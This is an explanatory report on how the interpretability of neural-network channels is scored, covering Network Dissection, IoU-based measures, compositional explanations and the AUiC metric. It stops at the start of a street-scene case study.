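# What a metric of channel interpretability in neural networks should satisfy

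## How a channel is scored for interpretability

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into new ones. A channel is one scalar-valued output of a layer. In a convolutional network, long the standard design for images, a layer repeats the same small computation at every position in the image, so each channel produces a grid of values called its activation map. The values are high where the image contains something the channel responds to and low elsewhere. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, has 256 channels. Channels are learned in training, not designed by hand, and some turn out to respond to things people have a word for. For example, one channel in a network that classifies places responds to table lamps, and one in a network that classifies objects responds to bicycle wheels (Bau, Zhou and colleagues,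 2017, *Network Dissection*).

A metric of channel interpretability is a rule for scoring that match. Such scores are mainly used to compare layers and networks. A person can guess at one channel's meaning by looking at the images that excite it, but a layer has hundreds of channels and there are many networks. Bau and colleagues counted the distinct concepts that at least one channel in a layer matched. ResNet had the highest count, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained to classify scenes scored higher than networks trained to classify objects. Within a network, channels for colours and textures dominated the early layers, while more channels for objects and their parts appeared in the late layers.

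Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values during training, to AlexNet appeared to cut the number of matched concepts sharply, though accuracy on scenes barely changed, from 50.0% to 50.5%. People want interpretability metrics to produce results like this, but the result is only as reliable as the metric. Batch normalisation also changes how a channel's values are distributed, so a metric sensitive to that distribution could fall even if the channels were no less interpretable.

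### Channels, neurons and sparse autoencoders

The same scoring works for more than channels. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the word "unit" for any scalar function of the network's input. A unit can be a channel, a single neuron, a direction in activation space (a fixed weighted sum of a layer's neurons) or a latent of a sparse autoencoder.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. The motive is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more features than it has neurons and packs them into overlapping directions. The SAE is meant to unpack them. As He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe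 it, an encoder maps a layer's activation vector $x$ to a much longer vector $z$, and a decoder turns $z$ into $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma(Ex + a), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets low values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices $E$ and $D$ and the vectors $a$ and $b$ to minimise the squared error between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the nonzero entries of $z$, so the SAE must represent each input with few nonzero entries. The entries of $z$ are called latents. He et al. trained SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents on the Qwen3 language models, with a target of 80 or 160 active latents per token (a word or piece of a word). At the sparsest setting of the larger SAE, the average latent is active on roughly one token in 800.

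A latent can be scored like a channel. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies SAEs to pixels, so the values of one latent over all pixels form a map. The latent counts as active wherever its value is not zero.

### The parts of a score

Oikarinen and colleagues rewrote the evaluation methods of 19 studies in one common form. In that form, even methods as different as asking a crowd worker to judge pictures and asking a language model to guess activations compare two lists of numbers over the same inputs, one for the unit's activations and one for the presence of the concept. A full score for a layer has five parts.

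The activations come from running the network on a probing dataset and recording the unit's value at each place, which may be a pixel, a token or a whole image. For pixels, the activation map must first be enlarged, because it is usually coarser than the image. For whole images, the map is usually reduced to its average or maximum, which discards where the activity was.

Scoring also requires a source of concept labels. A concept is a property that people can name or recognise, and for scoring it is defined as the set of places that have it. In Broden, the dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled, people outlined most concepts by hand, but texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. Labels can overlap: a pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Other studies use human raters, use a second model to guess where the concept occurs, or generate new images from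 a prompt and use the prompt as the label. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that when images are generated, the comparison images usually come from an ordinary dataset, and any that contain the concept are wrongly labelled as lacking it.

Many scores also need an activation threshold, the value above which the unit counts as active. Some researchers set it so that a fixed share of places, such as the top 5%, count as active, and others search for the threshold that gives the best match. For an SAE latent, zero is a natural threshold. Other scores don't need a threshold. In *NeuronScope* (2026), a simulator predicts a neuron's activations from a text description, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true values, so it reflects how strong the activations are.

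The remaining parts are a measure of how well activations agree with labels and a way to combine the channel scores into one number for the layer.

### Precision, recall, IoU and F1

Once a threshold is set, each pixel falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the channel is active on it and whether the concept covers it. For example, in a probing dataset of 10,000 pixels, the channel might be active on 100 and the concept might cover 100, with 50 pixels in both groups.

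| | Labelled with the concept | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel active | 50 ($n_{11}$) | 50 ($n_{10}$) | 100 |
| Channel inactive | 50 ($n_{01}$) | 9,850 ($n_{00}$) | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of active places that have the concept. Recall is the share of places with the concept where the channel is active. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of places where the channel is active and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

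$$\text{precision} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}} = \frac{50}{100} = 0.5 \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{01}} = \frac{50}{100} = 0.5$$

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} = \frac{50}{150} \approx 0.33 \qquad F_1 = \frac{2n_{11}}{2n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} = \frac{100}{200} = 0.5$$

None of these uses the large cell $n_{00}$, because including it can give a useless channel a high score. Plain accuracy, the share of pixels where channel and label agree, is 9,900 out of 10,000 here, or 0.99. A dead channel, which is never active, also gets 0.99 because it agrees with the label on every pixel without the concept.

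A channel with precision and recall of 0.5 has an IoU of only 0.33, because IoU penalizes both false positives and false negatives. Its reciprocal equals $1/\text{precision} + 1/\text{recall} - 1$, so IoU can never exceed the lower of precision and recall. IoU also changes with the threshold, even though the channel stays the same. If a lower threshold makes 200 pixels active, 80 of them labelled, precision drops to 0.4, recall rises to 0.8, and IoU rises slightly to 80/220, or 0.36.

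IoU and F1 carry the same information about a channel and a concept. Write $U$ for the union $n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}$, so that $\text{IoU} = n_{11}/U$. The denominator of F1 is then $n_{11}+U$, and dividing top and bottom by $U$ gives

$$F_1 = \frac{2n_{11}}{n_{11}+U} = \frac{2\,\text{IoU}}{1+\text{IoU}}$$

F1 rises steadily as IoU goes from 0 to 1, so a channel-concept pair with a higher IoU also has a higher F1, as Oikarinen and colleagues prove. But mean IoU and mean F1 can rank two layers in opposite orders. A layer with two channels at IoU 0 and 1 has a mean IoU of 0.5 and a mean F1 of 0.5. A layer with both channels at IoU 0.45 has a lower mean IoU (0.45) but a higher mean F1 (0.62).

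Papers differ in which quantity they call precision and which they call recall, depending on what they treat as the prediction. The definitions above follow the detector convention, which treats the channel's activity as the prediction and the labels as the truth. Oikarinen and colleagues' paper instead treats the concept as the prediction and the channel's activity as the truth, so its "Recall" is precision here and its "Precision" is recall here. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, who also co-wrote that paper, use the detector convention in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). This report uses the detector convention throughout the discussion below, whatever terms the source uses. IoU and F1 are the same under both conventions.

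The direction matters because precision misses labels that are too broad, while recall misses labels that are too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six images (dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo) and a neuron that is active on the three pets. The concept "animal" covers all six images, so its precision is 1, the same as for the correct concept "pet", but its recall is only 0.5. The concept "dog" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.67. Of the three concepts, only "pet" has an IoU of 1. A common way to check a label is to show people the images that activate a unit most and ask whether the label fits. This measures only precision, so it would accept "animal".

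### One concept, one channel, one layer

It is easy to confuse how well a given concept fits a channel with how interpretable the channel is. The fit is a score $s(k,c)$ for channel $k$ and concept $c$. For interpretability, the usual practice is to compute the fit for every concept on a list $C$ and keep the best:

$$S(k) = \max_{c \in C}\, s(k,c)$$

A low fit with "wheel" shows only that the channel is not a wheel detector. A low $S(k)$ is a stronger finding, but it still depends on the list of concepts. Bau and colleagues note that a channel will score badly if it matches an understandable concept that is missing from Broden.

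Different kinds of channel can also have the same best score. Suppose a channel is active on exactly two unrelated concepts, such as wheels and faces, that are equal in size and never overlap. Its IoU with either is 0.5. A channel that is active on exactly half of all wheel pixels, and nowhere else, also has an IoU of 0.5 with wheels. Most people would call the second channel interpretable, if unreliable, but hesitate over the first. Precision and recall distinguish the two. For wheels, the first channel has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, while the second has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

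To summarize a layer, researchers may count the channels whose score exceeds a pass mark, which is set separately from the activation threshold, or count the distinct concepts those channels match. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) reports both counts for 512 directions learned from a ResNet18 network. Of these, 407 passed, but they covered only 269 different concepts because many shared a concept with another direction.

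Counts also depend on the width of the layer. When Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet from 256 to 768 channels, many more concepts matched a channel. Widening it further to 1,024 and 2,048 channels added few. The widest layer has about as many distinct concepts as the one with 768 channels, but less than half as many per channel. Both figures are valid, but they measure different properties of the layer. In *Semantic Bottlenecks*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) take the fraction of channels that reach a threshold and average it over a range of thresholds. They call the result the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC).

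### What researchers have asked of a metric

With so many choices open, published scores are hard to compare. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, list the lack of unified evaluation metrics among the problems on which earlier surveys agree. A more basic step than picking a metric is to state what any metric should satisfy, and Losch and colleagues did this with three criteria:

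- The metric must be a single number on which 0 means that no alignment with a concept is possible and 1 means perfect overlap.
- It must not depend on the network's architecture, so that researchers can compare channels whose outputs follow different distributions.
- It must not favour concepts that fill a large area of the image over concepts that fill a small one, or the reverse.

Oikarinen and colleagues later added two requirements. A score should fall when they randomly delete half of a correct concept's labels, and also when they add as many false labels as there were true ones. Five of the 18 metrics they tested clearly passed, including IoU and F1.

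Yan and colleagues ask for stability, meaning that a different probing dataset should lead to the same concept. This is harder to achieve for rare concepts, because the precision of an IoU estimate depends on the number of pixels in the union, not on the size of the dataset. In the example above, the union contains 150 of the 10,000 pixels, so under their bound the IoU of 0.33 has a margin of about 0.11 either way at 95% confidence. The bound assumes that pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels are not, so the true margin is probably wider.

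A score should also distinguish what a network has learned from what would appear by chance. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs in which they held some components at or near random values. A standard automated interpretability score was 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs and 0.87 for the others. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that a channel's overlap with a concept doesn't show that the network uses the channel for that concept. For example, removing a channel that matches "wheel" might not affect the network's ability to recognise cars.

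## The view that channels should be counted against a fixed pass mark

On one view, a channel is interpretable if its active pixels match a nameable concept closely enough, and a layer's interpretability is measured by the number of concepts its channels match. Bau and colleagues built Network Dissection on this view in 2017. They treat each channel as a segmentation model, a program that marks the pixels belonging to a concept, and measure how well it marks each concept on their list.

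### How Network Dissection works

The list comes from Broden, which merges five image datasets and adds an automatic colour name for every pixel. Bau and colleagues combined synonyms, ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and kept only labels with at least ten example images. This left 1,197 concepts with very uneven coverage, averaging 59,250 example images per colour but 38 per scene.

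For each channel $k$, the procedure sets an activation threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the channel's values $a_k$ exceed, counting every position of the activation map in every image:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

The threshold depends only on the channel's own values, so multiplying them all by ten leaves the same positions active, though the rule usually has no exact solution for a channel with only two output values. Bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of their neighbours, then enlarges the map to the size of the label mask. The pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$ form the mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$. If $L_c(x)$ is the set of pixels labelled with concept $c$, the score is

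$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score adds up the intersections and unions across images before dividing, so images with a large union count for more. For example, if one image has an intersection of 90 pixels and a union of 100, and another has an intersection of 0 and a union of 10, the score is 90/110, or 0.82, whereas the average of the two images' IoUs is 0.45. The sums skip images that have no labels in the concept's category, so a texture channel isn't penalized for images in which nobody labelled textures.

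Each channel takes the concept with its highest IoU as its label, and it counts as a detector if that IoU exceeds the pass mark of 0.04. The layer's score, called the number of unique detectors, is the number of distinct concepts among the detectors' labels. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) ran the procedure on a layer of 512 channels and found that 15 of them had "pool table" as their best label, so those 15 channels together add at most one to the score.

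### The case for the count

The same procedure works on any convolutional network and needs no further training, only a run of the network over Broden. It produces a list of named concepts that a reader can compare with the images, and one easily understood whole number per layer.

It also uses the whole dataset, while people usually see only a channel's top images. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the original paper, gives an example in which channels are combined in a weighted sum. The sum's top images all seem to contain heads, but its IoU over all of Broden was lower than that of a single head channel, so the top images made the sum look better at detecting heads than it was.

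Network Dissection checked its labels against human judgement on two AlexNet networks, one for scenes and one for objects. Three people first wrote a short phrase for each channel after seeing its top image patches, and other raters decided whether the phrase was valid. For each channel with a valid phrase, raters then saw 15 images with the active patches highlighted and voted on whether a given phrase described most of the patches. The human phrases and the Network Dissection labels came in random order, and the raters didn't know which was which.

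| Convolutional layer | Channels with a valid human phrase | Human phrases accepted | Network Dissection labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The labels did best in the last layer, where raters accepted 75% of the labels for object channels. For texture channels in that layer, raters accepted only 39% of the labels, compared with 96% of the human phrases. According to Bau and colleagues, Broden's colours and textures can describe only a minority of the channels in the first layer.

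These checks of the names leave out the channels that people couldn't interpret, so they don't show how many of those would pass at 0.04 anyway.

### Rotating a layer

The best-known result from Network Dissection concerns whether single channels are special. A layer with 256 channels describes each position in an image with 256 numbers. A rotation replaces these numbers with 256 weighted sums of them, and loses no information because the reverse rotation recovers the originals. If $f$ is the network up to that layer, $g$ is the rest, and $Q$ is a rotation matrix, then the rotated representation is $r = Qf(x)$, and $g(Q^{T}r)$ equals the original output $g(f(x))$.

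Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and found 80% fewer unique detectors than in the original layer. They also tried partial rotations, and the count fell as the rotation grew. These results conflict with earlier work, which had found random combinations of channels to be as meaningful as the channels themselves. If that were right, a rotation would change which concepts appear in a layer but not how many.

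Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. They also retrained the later layers of the scene network from scratch, once on the original representation and once on a rotated one. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original and to 51.7% with the rotated one. A network can therefore lose most of its countable detectors and classify about as well as before, so Zhou and colleagues argue that interpretability needs its own measure.

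This is good evidence that the count responds to something real. The rotated layer has the same width, information and candidate concepts as the original, so none of these can explain the drop. The original channels are not necessarily the most interpretable directions, though. In *Unsupervised Interpretable Basis Extraction for Concept-Based Visual Explanations*, Doumanoglou, Asteriadis and Zarpalas (2023) searched, without concept labels, for a rotation after which few directions are active at each position. The directions they found scored better than the original channels on metrics that extend the unique-detector count and AUiC.

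### What the counts showed in 2017

Bau and colleagues used the count to compare training tasks as well as layers and architectures. To compare tasks, they trained the same AlexNet design on each one. Training on Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, gave the largest number of unique detectors. Networks trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from images or to predict the sound that goes with a video frame, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its inputs contained no colour. Detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Networks that started from different random weights ended with similar counts.

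The count also tended to rise with usefulness on other tasks. Networks with more object detectors generally did better when a simple classifier of human actions was trained on their last convolutional layer. But the best network, a ResNet trained on objects, had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on scenes.

The ranking of architectures depends on how one counts detectors. Zhou and colleagues added DenseNet to the comparison, and it came second to ResNet in unique detectors. When they divided the count by the number of channels in the layer, VGG came first. They preferred the plain count because it reflects how many different concepts a layer covers, but they acknowledge that it may favour large networks. They list other limitations: a channel may respond to something more specific than any Broden label, such as the leg of a wooden stool; several channels may represent one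 concept jointly; and the enlarged activation map may be a few pixels out of place.

### How much depends on 0.04

Neither paper explains why the pass mark is 0.04. Both state that a different mark changes the number of detectors in every network but leaves the order of the networks stable. Neither prints the counts at other marks, so a reader can't tell how wide a range the authors tried or how close any two networks' counts were at those marks.

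The ranking of layers can change with the pass mark. Suppose one layer has 100 channels that match distinct concepts at an IoU of 0.05, and another has 60 that do so at 0.30. With a pass mark of 0.04, the count is 100 for the first layer and 60 for the second, but raising the mark to 0.06 cuts the first layer's count to 0 and leaves the second's at 60. Real layers are less extreme, but many channels may lie close to the mark. In the layer that Mu and Andreas studied, the mean IoU with the best single concept was 0.059.

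The activation threshold also matters because it can change a channel's label. Zhou and colleagues varied the share of active positions from 0.25% to 4%. They found fewer object detectors below 0.5%, while at larger shares more channels matched general concepts such as colours and textures. For example, two channels that matched paintings and horses at 0.5% both matched "brown" at larger shares. They chose 0.5% because it brings out these specific concepts, but at that share even a perfect detector of a large concept can't score near 1. *Shape or Texture* (2021), which used Network Dissection to count texture channels, also names the activation threshold and the pass mark as choices that affected its result.

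An IoU of 0.04 is also a weak basis for calling a channel a detector. It corresponds to an F1 of 0.08, so precision and recall can't both be above 0.08. Zhou and colleagues report much higher IoUs for the best channels, above 0.25 for buses and aeroplanes, which corresponds to an F1 above 0.4. The count gives these channels the same weight as one that barely passes.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) took up this objection with a different test in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They selected a few channels in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet that earlier Network Dissection work had described as object detectors, and measured how well each one separated images of the object from other images. The channels missed many images of the object and were active on many images without it. Gale and colleagues conclude that the hidden layers of these networks don't learn object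 detectors. That conclusion is broad for so few channels, and separating whole images is a different task from matching an object's pixels. Still, the result is consistent with the low IoUs, and most channels that pass would be more accurately described as "partly aligned with the concept".

### A threshold chosen from the data

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, replaced the fixed 0.5%. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images realistic enough to fool a second network. Nobody has labelled the images that a generator makes, so a separate segmentation network supplied the concept labels. For each pair of channel $u$ and concept $c$, they chose the threshold

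$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(r_u > t;\, s_c)}{H(r_u > t,\, s_c)}$$

where $r_u$ is the channel's enlarged activation map and $s_c$ marks the pixels with the concept. The joint entropy $H$ measures the uncertainty about activity and label together, and the mutual information $I$ is the part of it that the two share. The ratio is 0 when activity tells nothing about the label and 1 when each fully determines the other.

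In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels, the ratio is 0.19 at the threshold that makes 100 pixels active and 0.22 at the threshold that makes 200 active, so this rule would select the lower threshold. A channel can now be active on a small area for the concept "lamp" and on a large area for "sofa". The threshold is chosen on separate validation images, so the choice doesn't inflate the final IoU.

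The pass mark was still fixed, and a channel counted if its IoU was above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy above 0.75. The test of this mark covered 512 channels of a network that generates images of living rooms, and human raters wrote 3,728 short descriptions for these channels. For 201 channels, at least half the descriptions used the same word. Of these, 154 also passed the IoU mark, and most raters accepted the automatic label for 149 of the 154. The other 47 failed, in some cases because the segmentation network had no label for what people saw, such as the white bars above and below a widescreen picture. This is a more direct test of the pass mark than the 2017 check, because it shows that the mark excluded about a quarter of the channels that people could name. A complete test would also count how many of the remaining 311 channels passed.

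### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas kept the 0.5% threshold but enlarged the set of labels to include formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search. At each step they extended the ten best formulas by one concept and kept the ten with the highest IoU. On the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts.

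One channel's best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of length three raised the IoU to 0.12, and one of length ten, which combined baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds but excluded football fields, raised it to 0.17. The single label passes the 0.04 mark but is misleading, because the channel responds to sports grounds in general.

But a higher IoU alone doesn't show that the explanation is better. A single concept also counts as a formula, so the best score over formulas is never lower than the best score over single concepts. A long enough chain of ORs can also raise the score of a channel that responds to unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 channels by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated concepts. A pass mark set for single concepts therefore means something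 different when formulas are allowed.

Formulas also make the count of unique detectors less informative. With single concepts, 42% of the labels in the layer belonged to just one channel. This rose to 97% with formulas of length three and 100% with length ten. If every channel has its own label, the number of distinct labels equals the number of channels that pass, so it no longer shows how varied the layer's concepts are.

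### Use in 2025 and 2026

Network Dissection is now used mainly to label channels and as the base for compositional explanations. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025, revised May 2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, call it the seminal work and describe the top 0.5% as the common threshold. They developed a search that is guaranteed to find the formula with the highest IoU, under the usual restrictions on how formulas combine concepts. Where concepts overlap, 10–40% of the formulas from beam search were not the best available, so the published labels for those channels depend partly on the search method.

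Researchers have also moved away from looking only at the highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) computes IoU for separate ranges of a channel's values, so one channel can have different explanations for weak and strong activity. The count of distinct concepts is still used, for example in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. But *CoSy* (2024) notes that Network Dissection and its compositional extension require datasets with segmentation masks, which label each pixel, and apply mainly to convolutional networks.

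## Three stated criteria and the metric built to meet them

Losch and colleagues agreed with Network Dissection on what makes a channel interpretable but disagreed on how to measure it. They were building networks that label street scenes, a task in autonomous driving, and wanted engineers to be able to interpret the inner layers. To show that a redesigned layer was easier to interpret than an ordinary one, they needed a measure that worked for both.

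In an earlier paper, *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (2019), Losch, Fritz and Schiele trained 70 channels to each detect one part or material, such as a car wheel or brick, and inserted them as a layer into a trained network. They checked that the network still labelled scenes well, then switched groups of channels off. With the layer at one position in the network, switching off the channels for building-related concepts cut the IoU on buildings from 91.4% to 0. Nobody can repeat this test on an ordinary layer, because its channels have no assigned concepts.

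In the short workshop paper *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele proposed three criteria for a measure of what they call inspectability, and proposed AUiC as a metric that meets them. They kept the criteria and the metric in their 2021 journal article and tested AUiC on more networks and labels.

### The reasons for the criteria

Each criterion responds to a fault that Losch and colleagues saw in Network Dissection.

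**The ends of the scale should have clear meanings.** A score of 0 should mean that no channel aligns with a concept, and 1 that every channel aligns perfectly with one. If Network Dissection reports the share of channels that pass its IoU threshold, a score of 1 means only that every channel has an IoU above 0.04. Losch and colleagues say this gives "a false sense of security".

**Independence from the architecture.** Networks use different activation functions, and the channels of some layers output only 0 or 1. For such a channel, the 0.5% rule may set the threshold at 1. No value exceeds 1, so the channel counts as inactive everywhere. This happened in one of the paper's own layers, where Network Dissection's default settings matched 4 of 25 channels to a concept and the paper's method matched 20.

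**No bias toward large or small concepts.** The same errors lower IoU more for small concepts than for large ones. If a concept covers two pixels and the channel is active on one of them and on one wrong pixel, the IoU is 1/3. With the same two errors on a concept of 200 pixels, the IoU is 199/201, or 0.99. This bias can also mislabel a channel, because the method picks the concept with the highest score. With plain IoU, channels trained on hair, lampshades and wood got labels such as "torso", "painted" and "brown".

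All three criteria are about making scores comparable. None requires a channel with a higher score to be easier for people to understand. Network Dissection had tested its labels against human ratings, but Losch and colleagues didn't do this for AUiC.

### Scoring one channel

AUiC starts from a modified IoU. Losch and colleagues compute the usual IoU for the concept and a second IoU between the inactive pixels and the unlabelled ones, and take the mean of the two. They write it mIoU, a name that researchers also use for the accuracy of segmentation networks, so "balanced IoU" is clearer. For channel $k$, concept $c$ and activation threshold $\theta$, it is

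$$B_{k,c}(\theta) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|} + \frac{\sum_x |\overline{M_k}(x) \cap \overline{L_c}(x)|}{\sum_x |\overline{M_k}(x) \cup \overline{L_c}(x)|}\right)$$

where $M_k(x)$ and $L_c(x)$ are the active and labelled pixels of image $x$, as before, and a bar means all the other pixels. In terms of the four cells of the earlier table, this is

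$$B = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n_{11}}{n_{11}+n_{10}+n_{01}} + \frac{n_{00}}{n_{00}+n_{10}+n_{01}}\right)$$

In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels, the IoU for the concept was 0.33. The IoU for its absence is 9,850/9,950, or 0.99, so the balanced IoU is 0.66.

As in Network Dissection, the metric sums over the whole dataset before dividing, so false positives in images without the concept count in proportion to their number.

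The next step is to find the threshold that gives the highest balanced IoU, separately for each channel and concept:

$$\theta^*_{k,c} = \arg\max_{\theta}\, B_{k,c}(\theta)$$

In the same example, lowering the threshold so that 200 pixels are active, 80 of them labelled, raises the balanced IoU from 0.66 to 0.67, so the search would select the lower threshold. The search is meant to satisfy the second criterion. Any rescaling that keeps the order of a channel's values leaves the best score unchanged, and the search also works for a channel with only two output values.

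The search takes far more work than setting one threshold per channel. In the study's largest case, a layer with 4,096 channels and a list of 729 concepts, AUiC needs almost three million thresholds.

Finally, each channel takes the concept with the highest balanced IoU at its best threshold, and that value is the channel's score:

$$B_k = \max_{c}\, B_{k,c}(\theta^*_{k,c})$$

The formulas use the same images to choose the threshold and compute the score, which can inflate the score, particularly when the dataset is small. *GAN Dissection* uses separate images for the two steps.

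### From channel scores to AUiC

A fixed pass mark $\xi$ would give the share of channels with $B_k \geq \xi$. Losch and colleagues compute this share for every mark from 0.5 to 1 and take the area under the resulting curve. For a layer with $K$ channels,

$$\text{AUiC} = 2\int_{0.5}^{1} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[B_k \geq \xi]\, d\xi$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The factor of 2 stretches the result to the range from 0 to 1, because the interval has a length of only 0.5.

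The integral has a simple closed form. A single channel passes every mark from 0.5 up to its own score and none above, so its area is $B_k - 0.5$, or 0 if its score is below 0.5. Doubling the area and averaging over channels gives

$$\text{AUiC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; 2B_k - 1)$$

*When can an interpretability claim be trusted?* (2026) proves the same identity for a different metric, the feature recovery rate, which is the share of features whose score reaches a given threshold. If this share is plotted against thresholds from 0 to 1, the area under the curve equals the mean score.

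For example, if a layer's four channels score 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.45, they contribute 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 and 0, so AUiC is 1.50/4, or 0.375. The curve gives the same answer. Three quarters of the channels pass at thresholds between 0.50 and 0.55, half between 0.55 and 0.75, and a quarter between 0.75 and 0.95. The area is 0.0375 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1875, and twice that is 0.375.

Very different layers can have this value:

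| Layer | Balanced IoU of its channels | Share above 0.6 | Share above 0.9 | AUiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.75, 0.55, 0.45 | 50% | 25% | 0.375 |
| B | four channels at 0.6875 | 100% | 0% | 0.375 |
| C | three at 1, five at 0.5 or below | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0.375 |

Layer C has three perfect detectors and five channels that match nothing, while every channel in layer B is a mediocre detector. An engineer who needs a few reliable channels would prefer C. This difference is visible in the curve but not in the area under it, so a study that reports AUiC should also show the curve or the individual scores.

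The closed form also shows that AUiC is an ordinary average of channel scores, rescaled and cut off at the bottom. Losch and colleagues removed the pass mark, so AUiC no longer jumps when many channels lie near one, as the count of unique detectors can. But the lower limit of 0.5 is still a fixed choice, and channels below it all count the same. This limit is a sensible place to start, because a channel that is never active scores just under 0.5 for a small concept (0.495 in the 10,000-pixel example). A channel can score as low as 0.45 only if every concept on the list covers at least a tenth of the pixels, because otherwise a threshold high enough to silence the channel would give a higher score.

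Writing out $2B_k - 1$ shows how a channel's contribution relates to plain IoU:

$$2B_k - 1 = \text{IoU}_{\text{present}} + \text{IoU}_{\text{absent}} - 1$$

In the 10,000-pixel example this is 0.33 + 0.99 − 1, or 0.32, close to the plain IoU of 0.33. A balanced IoU of 0.66 therefore shouldn't be read as a plain IoU of 0.66.

AUiC divides by the number of channels, so it also depends on how many of them match nothing. Adding eight silent channels to layer C would halve its AUiC to 0.19 without changing its three perfect detectors or its count of unique detectors. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose, because the wider layer is worse for someone who has to read every channel but not for someone looking for a wheel detector.

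### The stability score

AUiC scores each channel at its single best threshold and ignores what the channel does at other values. Suppose a channel has high values on cars and low but positive values on buildings. A threshold between the two makes it a good car detector, so it scores well. But the later layers of the network don't apply this threshold, so they also receive the low values on buildings.

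Losch and colleagues therefore added a companion score. They keep the channel's concept $c^*$ and replace the best balanced IoU with the area under balanced IoU as the threshold varies:

$$\Lambda_k = \int B_{k,c^*}(\theta)\, d\theta$$

They then put $\Lambda_k$ through the same calculation as AUiC and divide by AUiC. With the closed form, the stability score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k \max(0,\; 2\Lambda_k - 1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\; 2B_k - 1)}$$

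A channel with a balanced IoU of 0.80 at its best threshold but an average of 0.55 over all thresholds contributes 0.60 to the denominator and 0.10 to the numerator. A layer of such channels would have a stability of 0.17. A channel that outputs only 0 or 1 has the same active pixels at every threshold between 0 and 1, so its $\Lambda_k$ equals its $B_k$ and its stability is 1.

Stability is separate from alignment. A two-valued channel that matches its concept poorly is as stable as a perfect one if its balanced IoU is above 0.5. The published formula also gives no limits for the integral. $\Lambda_k$ is an average only if the thresholds cover a range of length 1, which suits outputs between 0 and 1. For a channel with values from −20 to 50, the result depends on the rescaling, so the stability score satisfies the second criterion less clearly than AUiC does.

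### The street-scene case study

Losch and colleagues tested AUiC on networks that assign each pixel of a street photograph to one of 19 classes, such as road, car or person. The photographs came from the Cityscapes dataset, which has 2,975 labelled images for training and 500 for validation. They used two networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet, both built on ResNet-101, which processes an image in successive stages. They inserted two kinds of bottleneck into the trained networks. A bottleneck is a layer with far fewer channels than its neighbours, so everything after it depends on those few channels.

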